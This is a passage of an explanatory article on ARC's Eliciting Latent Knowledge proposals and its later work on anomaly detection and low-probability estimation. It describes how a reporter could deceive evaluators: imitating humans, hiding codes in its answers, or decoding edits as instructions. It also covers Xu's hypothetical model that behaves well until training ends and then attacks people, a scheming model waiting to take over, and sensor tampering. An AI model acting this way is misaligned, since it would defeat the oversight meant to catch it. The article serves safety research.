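Some entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer about any two situations that look the same on camera, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Others proposed testing whether another network could easily turn the reporter into a predictor of human behaviour. But a scrambled human simulator would pass this test, and might still be simpler than the direct translator. The best proposals of these kinds received honourable mentions.

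The largest group of prizewinners rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI. *ELK contest submission*, by Varma, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, makes the predictor rely on the reporter's output, so a reporter that loses information makes the predictions worse. The obvious way for the reporter to cheat is to hide a code in the phrasing of its answers. Developers can restrict it to short answers and check them for consistency, but it may still be able to hide a code in details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Nobody knows whether a reporter could do this efficiently, so the Alignment Research Center calls the idea that it could "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world".

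Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. In a series of example cases, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the camera misses the movement. The human simulator then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change with large consequences. ARC is referring to the predictor's internal format, but the example suggests that continuity would be hard to define for text.

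Several winning proposals limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. If the reporter chooses which activations to read, the robber who rigs the camera first defeats the proposal. If developers choose them in advance, ARC objects that a predictor may not keep a given kind of fact in any predictable place. The "quirky" language models are some evidence against this objection for simple facts, since probes fixed in advance could find the right answers in their middle layers. Another proposal compressed the predictor's state before the reporter received it. The compressor might then keep only what a human would believe, but ARC isn't sure it could do this with a feasible amount of computation.

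Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor's state. Developers would make the smallest change to the state that flips one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could check one part of the state for signs of editing, decode any edit as an instruction, and output what a human would expect in the imagined case.

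Others suggested training a series of reporters for steadily stronger predictors. The first might be honest because translating a simple predictor is easy, and each later one would need only a small update. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that systems trained to be honest early on will stay honest. In its counterexample, the predictor acquires an entirely new way of predicting, and adding a human simulator is easier than adding another translator. Developers who save copies of a language model throughout pretraining could apply the proposal to them and test whether the best translation changes gradually or in jumps.

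### What the authors would do in practice

The Alignment Research Center says in the prize rules that situations like its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". The counterexamples allow the predictor to be arbitrarily larger than the human's model, and translation to be arbitrarily complex and slow. No real network is arbitrarily large, so a counterexample matters in practice only if a real network can be large enough to make the method fail. The caricature in which a method breaks at 10¹² parameters instead of 10⁹ shows how far the authors think this threshold could move, but not where it lies for a language model.

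Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyone who had to use a powerful AI with little preparation train many reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is probably imitating humans, so when reporters disagree, there is reason to believe the more alarming report. This stops working if developers reward any of the reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

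They would vary the penalties and the data. Some labels would come from different people who make different mistakes, some from extremely careful work, and some from cases designed to be hard for a bad reporter. They would also like to train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that it cannot predict with certainty what the human evaluators can detect. This would be difficult with a language model, because its pretraining text already contains a lot about what people can detect.

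The authors think this combination could plausibly work for ontology identification, but they expect it to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that carry out learned optimisation. In learned optimisation, the network runs a search or trains a smaller model while working out its answer. That inner process may have latent knowledge of its own, which the outer reporter cannot read. Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which may be a mild form of learned optimisation.

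The authors were still fairly optimistic in 2021. Several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest counterexample, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty lay behind the many technical ones. Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. In the discussion after the contest, a researcher at ARC put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at maybe one in three. The approach that excited the authors most in 2021, though among the vaguest, was to distinguish the two reporters by the *reasons* their answers are consistent.

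## ARC's later work on explaining model behaviour, and where language models enter

A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is consistent, whereas a bad reporter has to adjust its answers to make them consistent. A training method that could distinguish these reasons would not depend on finding inconsistencies in the bad reporter's answers. Christiano reported in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an ARC post on joint work with Xu, that by November 2022 ARC was working almost entirely on this idea. In the comments, he wrote that the team's first attempts, such as penalties, did not require solving philosophical problems, but that the team had now "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the usual reason.

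The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three steps: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether an explanation covers a particular case. ARC had no simple account of why the second step should be feasible, and expected the main technical risk to be in that step.

### Estimates that start from independence

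A proof that a network behaves in a certain way would explain the behaviour, but Christiano does not expect to find proofs for complex models. ARC looks instead for heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that can change as new considerations come up. Such an argument usually starts from the presumption that two quantities are independent, and researchers correct the estimate if they find a connection. Mathematicians reason this way informally when they estimate how often two numbers that differ by two are both prime. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu ask how to turn such reasoning into a formal method.

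Xu gave a small example in an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. The vault has a camera and a scale, and a diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. Let X and Y be 1 when the camera and the scale report a diamond, and 0 otherwise. If they were independent, the chance that both report one would be

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

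In fact both report a diamond in half of the cases, because the same diamond sets off both. The corrected estimate adds their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together. If each sensor simply copies whether the diamond is there, the covariance equals the variance of the diamond's presence, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

The correction comes from the diamond, so it explains why the sensors agree. Counting how often both sensors report a diamond would also give 0.5, but it wouldn't explain the agreement.

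### Looking for the normal reason

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements, as when a factory discards a part of the wrong size. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks at how a model arrives at its output. An ordinary-looking input can set off unusual processing, and a strange input can go through the usual processing. Christiano's version works like this:

1. Choose a function f that runs the model and measures one property of its output, such as whether the predicted video shows the diamond in place.
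2. Collect a training set D in which that property nearly always arises for the right reason. In the vault, the diamond looks safe because it is safe.
3. Find an explanation π of f's behaviour on D, in terms of the model's weights and the kinds of input in D.
4. For a new input x\*, work out how much of f(x\*) − E[f], the difference from the average on D, the mechanisms in π account for.

Suppose the explanation is that the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the explanation does not cover this case. According to Christiano, it would not cover the swap even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them,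 whereas the swap is a very large disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement.

A real explanation will contain many mechanisms, and may include tampering if tampering happened occasionally in training. ARC therefore proposed choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for, and considering every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D. If any of these parts fails to explain the new case, the method flags that case.

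Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diamond looks safe in 80 per cent of the training cases: 60 per cent because nobody tries to steal it, 19.99 per cent because the vault stops a robber, and 0.01 per cent because of tampering. If ε is 0.001, an acceptable explanation must cover at least 79.92 of the 80 percentage points. An explanation that leaves out tampering still covers 79.99, so the method flags a new case of tampering. One that leaves out the vault's defences covers only 60.01, so every acceptable explanation includes them and the method doesn't flag a successful defence.

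Christiano also asked whether there is always an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart. For example, one simple test for primes checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every whole number x, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A small change to the test removes such coincidences. He knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to tell them apart, and he asked readers to look for one.

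### When the model should do something new

If robbers never came during training, leaving the vault's defences out of the explanation would barely weaken it, and the method would flag a successful defence as well as tampering. Xu proposes requiring that the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason, but allowing it to remain in the vault for any reason. In one of Filan's examples, the devil turns up and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. The AI has never protected a diamond this way before, but if it wins, the camera still shows a diamond for the normal reason, which is that the diamond is there.

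ARC's tentative method for this uses two sensors. It tests whether an explanation can account for each sensor's reading on the new input without accounting for their agreement. After a chess victory, to explain either reading, the explanation has to include the fact that the diamond is safe. The training cases already require it to include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, so it accounts for the agreement too. If someone has tampered with both sensors, the tampering explains each reading, but nothing in training requires the explanation to connect the two acts of tampering. The agreement is then unexplained, and the method flags the case. Christiano thought this plausible for simple explanations and mostly put it aside until ARC had a better definition of an explanation.

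The same method might catch a model that behaves well only until it sees an opportunity. Xu imagines a model that checks the date each day and plans to attack people from day 50, after training ends on day 40. An explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the method raises an alarm even if nobody knows what the model will do next. But a harmless check of the calendar year would also set off the alarm. Filan mentioned Bing's chatbot Sydney, which had not been told in training that the year was 2023 but met users who insisted that it was.

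Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training set. With a million training cases, the method could flag every new mechanism and still raise only about one false alarm per million inputs. Once the distribution changes, much depends on how broadly one describes a mechanism. Filan objected that, at a high enough level, a scheming model is always doing the same thing, waiting until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". He was also deliberately making the unrealistic assumption that researchers could already see how the network reasons.

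### Pairs of mechanisms in a language model

Language models come into the 2022 post as a source of test problems. Christiano first suggests backdoors, in which a researcher trains a model to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger, because it is then easy to check whether a detector works. For something less artificial, he lists outputs that a language model could produce in more than one way:

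| Output | One mechanism | Another mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A story character answers a factual question wrongly | The model does not know the answer | The model thinks the character does not know, or would lie |
| A person answers two forms of a question consistently | The model recognises that it is the same question | The model gives the same answer by coincidence |
| A character screams | The model thinks the character is scared | The model thinks the character is excited |
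| The model says that at least one of two claims is true | It thinks the first is true | It thinks the second is true |
| One event happens at 12:03 pm and another at 12:04 pm | The model thinks they were a minute apart | The model thinks the second was due almost exactly 24 hours later |

A researcher would start with many cases of one mechanism and try to recognise new cases of the other. The story character example comes closest to ELK, because the task is to separate what the model knows from what it expects someone to say, although the vault has no such character. These problems are harder to score than backdoors because the researcher did not insert the mechanisms and needs another way to find out which one was at work.

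Christiano did not present the pairs as cases of ELK. He wrote that existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK" but do pose hard problems of anomaly detection, which he thought were better research targets. He used small simulated worlds for toy versions of ELK. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In training, two distant sensors fire 200 steps apart only when a single glider, a kind of moving pattern, travels from one to the other. A detector must recognise new cases in which two separate gliders arrive with the same timing. Christiano expected such problems to be easy to solve as ELK problems, since there is little reason for the human simulator to be simpler than the direct translator, and training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work. Solving them through mechanistic anomaly detection seemed harder to him, but more likely to lead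 to a method for difficult cases.

The first results on language models were mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Johnston and colleagues, tested detectors with many different internal features and scoring rules on models that err when the prompt mentions Bob. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, by the interpretability team at the research group EleutherAI, describes new detectors that used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. None consistently beat simpler detectors that use only activations.

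This is evidence that present interpretability tools are not enough. It is weaker evidence against ARC's own proposal, because nobody has heuristic explanations of these models to test.

### From small transformers to random networks

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) still gives ELK as one of two central problems, along with keeping a system aligned on unfamiliar inputs. It describes low probability estimation as a second use for explanations, alongside anomaly detection. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a trillion, developers who run it a million times will almost certainly not see it happen. An explanation of how the model works might still let them estimate the risk.

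ARC researchers tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), comparing methods on eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. Some methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the approach closest to heuristic arguments, and others search for inputs that produce the rare output. On one model, a constant guess scored 6.5 on average (lower is better), the best extrapolation method 3.8 and the best search method 2.2. On another, the scores were 6.9, 4.9 and 3.2. ARC concludes that the method inspired by explanations beat simple sampling but not search. Search could still fail in theory, for instance if finding the dangerous input meant reversing a cryptographic function.

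ARC then moved to simpler networks, as Jacob Hilton of ARC explained in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Its work since 2025 centres on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a "mechanistic" method can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. Such a method must not rely on unexamined cases resembling the examined ones. Michael Winer illustrates this in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, scoring +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a thousand of these scores add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic method starts from a guess of zero and changes it only for the numbers it has checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or almost zero. This caution matters because an AI system may have learned to look good on exactly the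 inputs people test.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that the principle can hold in a simple setting. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple function to them. The networks had random weights and received random inputs. The researchers' algorithm estimates the average output without running any inputs through the network. It carries forward the means and covariances of each layer's activations, along with higher-order corrections, similar to the correction to the product of averages in the two-sensor example.

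For networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling when they included the highest-order corrections. With four layers and as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their typical error was under 30 per cent even for events a hundred times too rare to estimate from that many samples.

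The largest of these networks has 12 hidden layers and about 850,000 weights, while the largest language models have trillions. The networks are also untrained, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and suggest treating their weights as part structure and part noise. Winer describes an extension to transformers as work ARC could hand to an academic, and says ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs such as the messages people send to ChatGPT.

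### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that this work will carry over to models trained on real data. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he asks why GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full answer would involve the 2008 election and much of earlier history, none of which is in the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to include the pairing as an unexplained fact about its training text. But if any regularity can be left unexplained in this way, the explanation could also include, as an unexplained fact, that the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to, and a deceptive model would go unnoticed.

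The opposite mistake is to explain more than the model knows. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that the two are connected. A search that rewards deeper explanations could then use all its resources rediscovering gravity. The difficulty starts in pretraining. Matolcsi finds it daunting that ARC would have to explain why the model predicts text well, in a way general enough to be adapted to explain whatever it does after fine-tuning.

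Matolcsi also expects many false alarms from anomaly detection, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He thinks an AI could hire people to tamper with the sensors. Removing the hiring from the story would remove all the false readings together, so a method that looks for mismatched sensors might find nothing wrong.

ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to its readers, and several people there replied to them. One argued that gradient descent already learns which facts to memorise and which to derive, so training explanations with a good loss could do the same. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, whereas ARC's explanations must reveal scheming even when it doesn't affect performance. Another respondent conceded that no realistic application can avoid brute facts about the data.

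In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the training data may go unexplained, and the simpler they are, the better. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough for a tiny set of parameters to represent. The fact that a certain model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation built on simple facts would not include it as an assumption. ARC hopes to find a single explanation for a trillion-parameter network that is about the same size as the network. This approach gives a principled reason to treat the two facts differently, but ARC has yet to try it on a trained language model, where there are brute facts about what people write throughout. The researcher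 said it is not ARC's main focus at present.

### What became of ELK

Winer's 2026 account of the agenda lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. His list of the agenda's ingredients does not include ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as sensible philosophy but hard to translate into experiments on current models, and notes that ARC has since changed its agenda.

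In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back as executive director in 2026, plans to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and build a better training loss from those predictions. He does not name ELK as a goal either, but he includes the old idea in a footnote, writing that explanations should also help to define a loss in terms of what causes the things people observe. He has spent little time on this lately because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

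He now uses a language model as his example of what ARC cannot yet explain. He can give GPT-5.6 random maths problems and measure how often it solves them, but he cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
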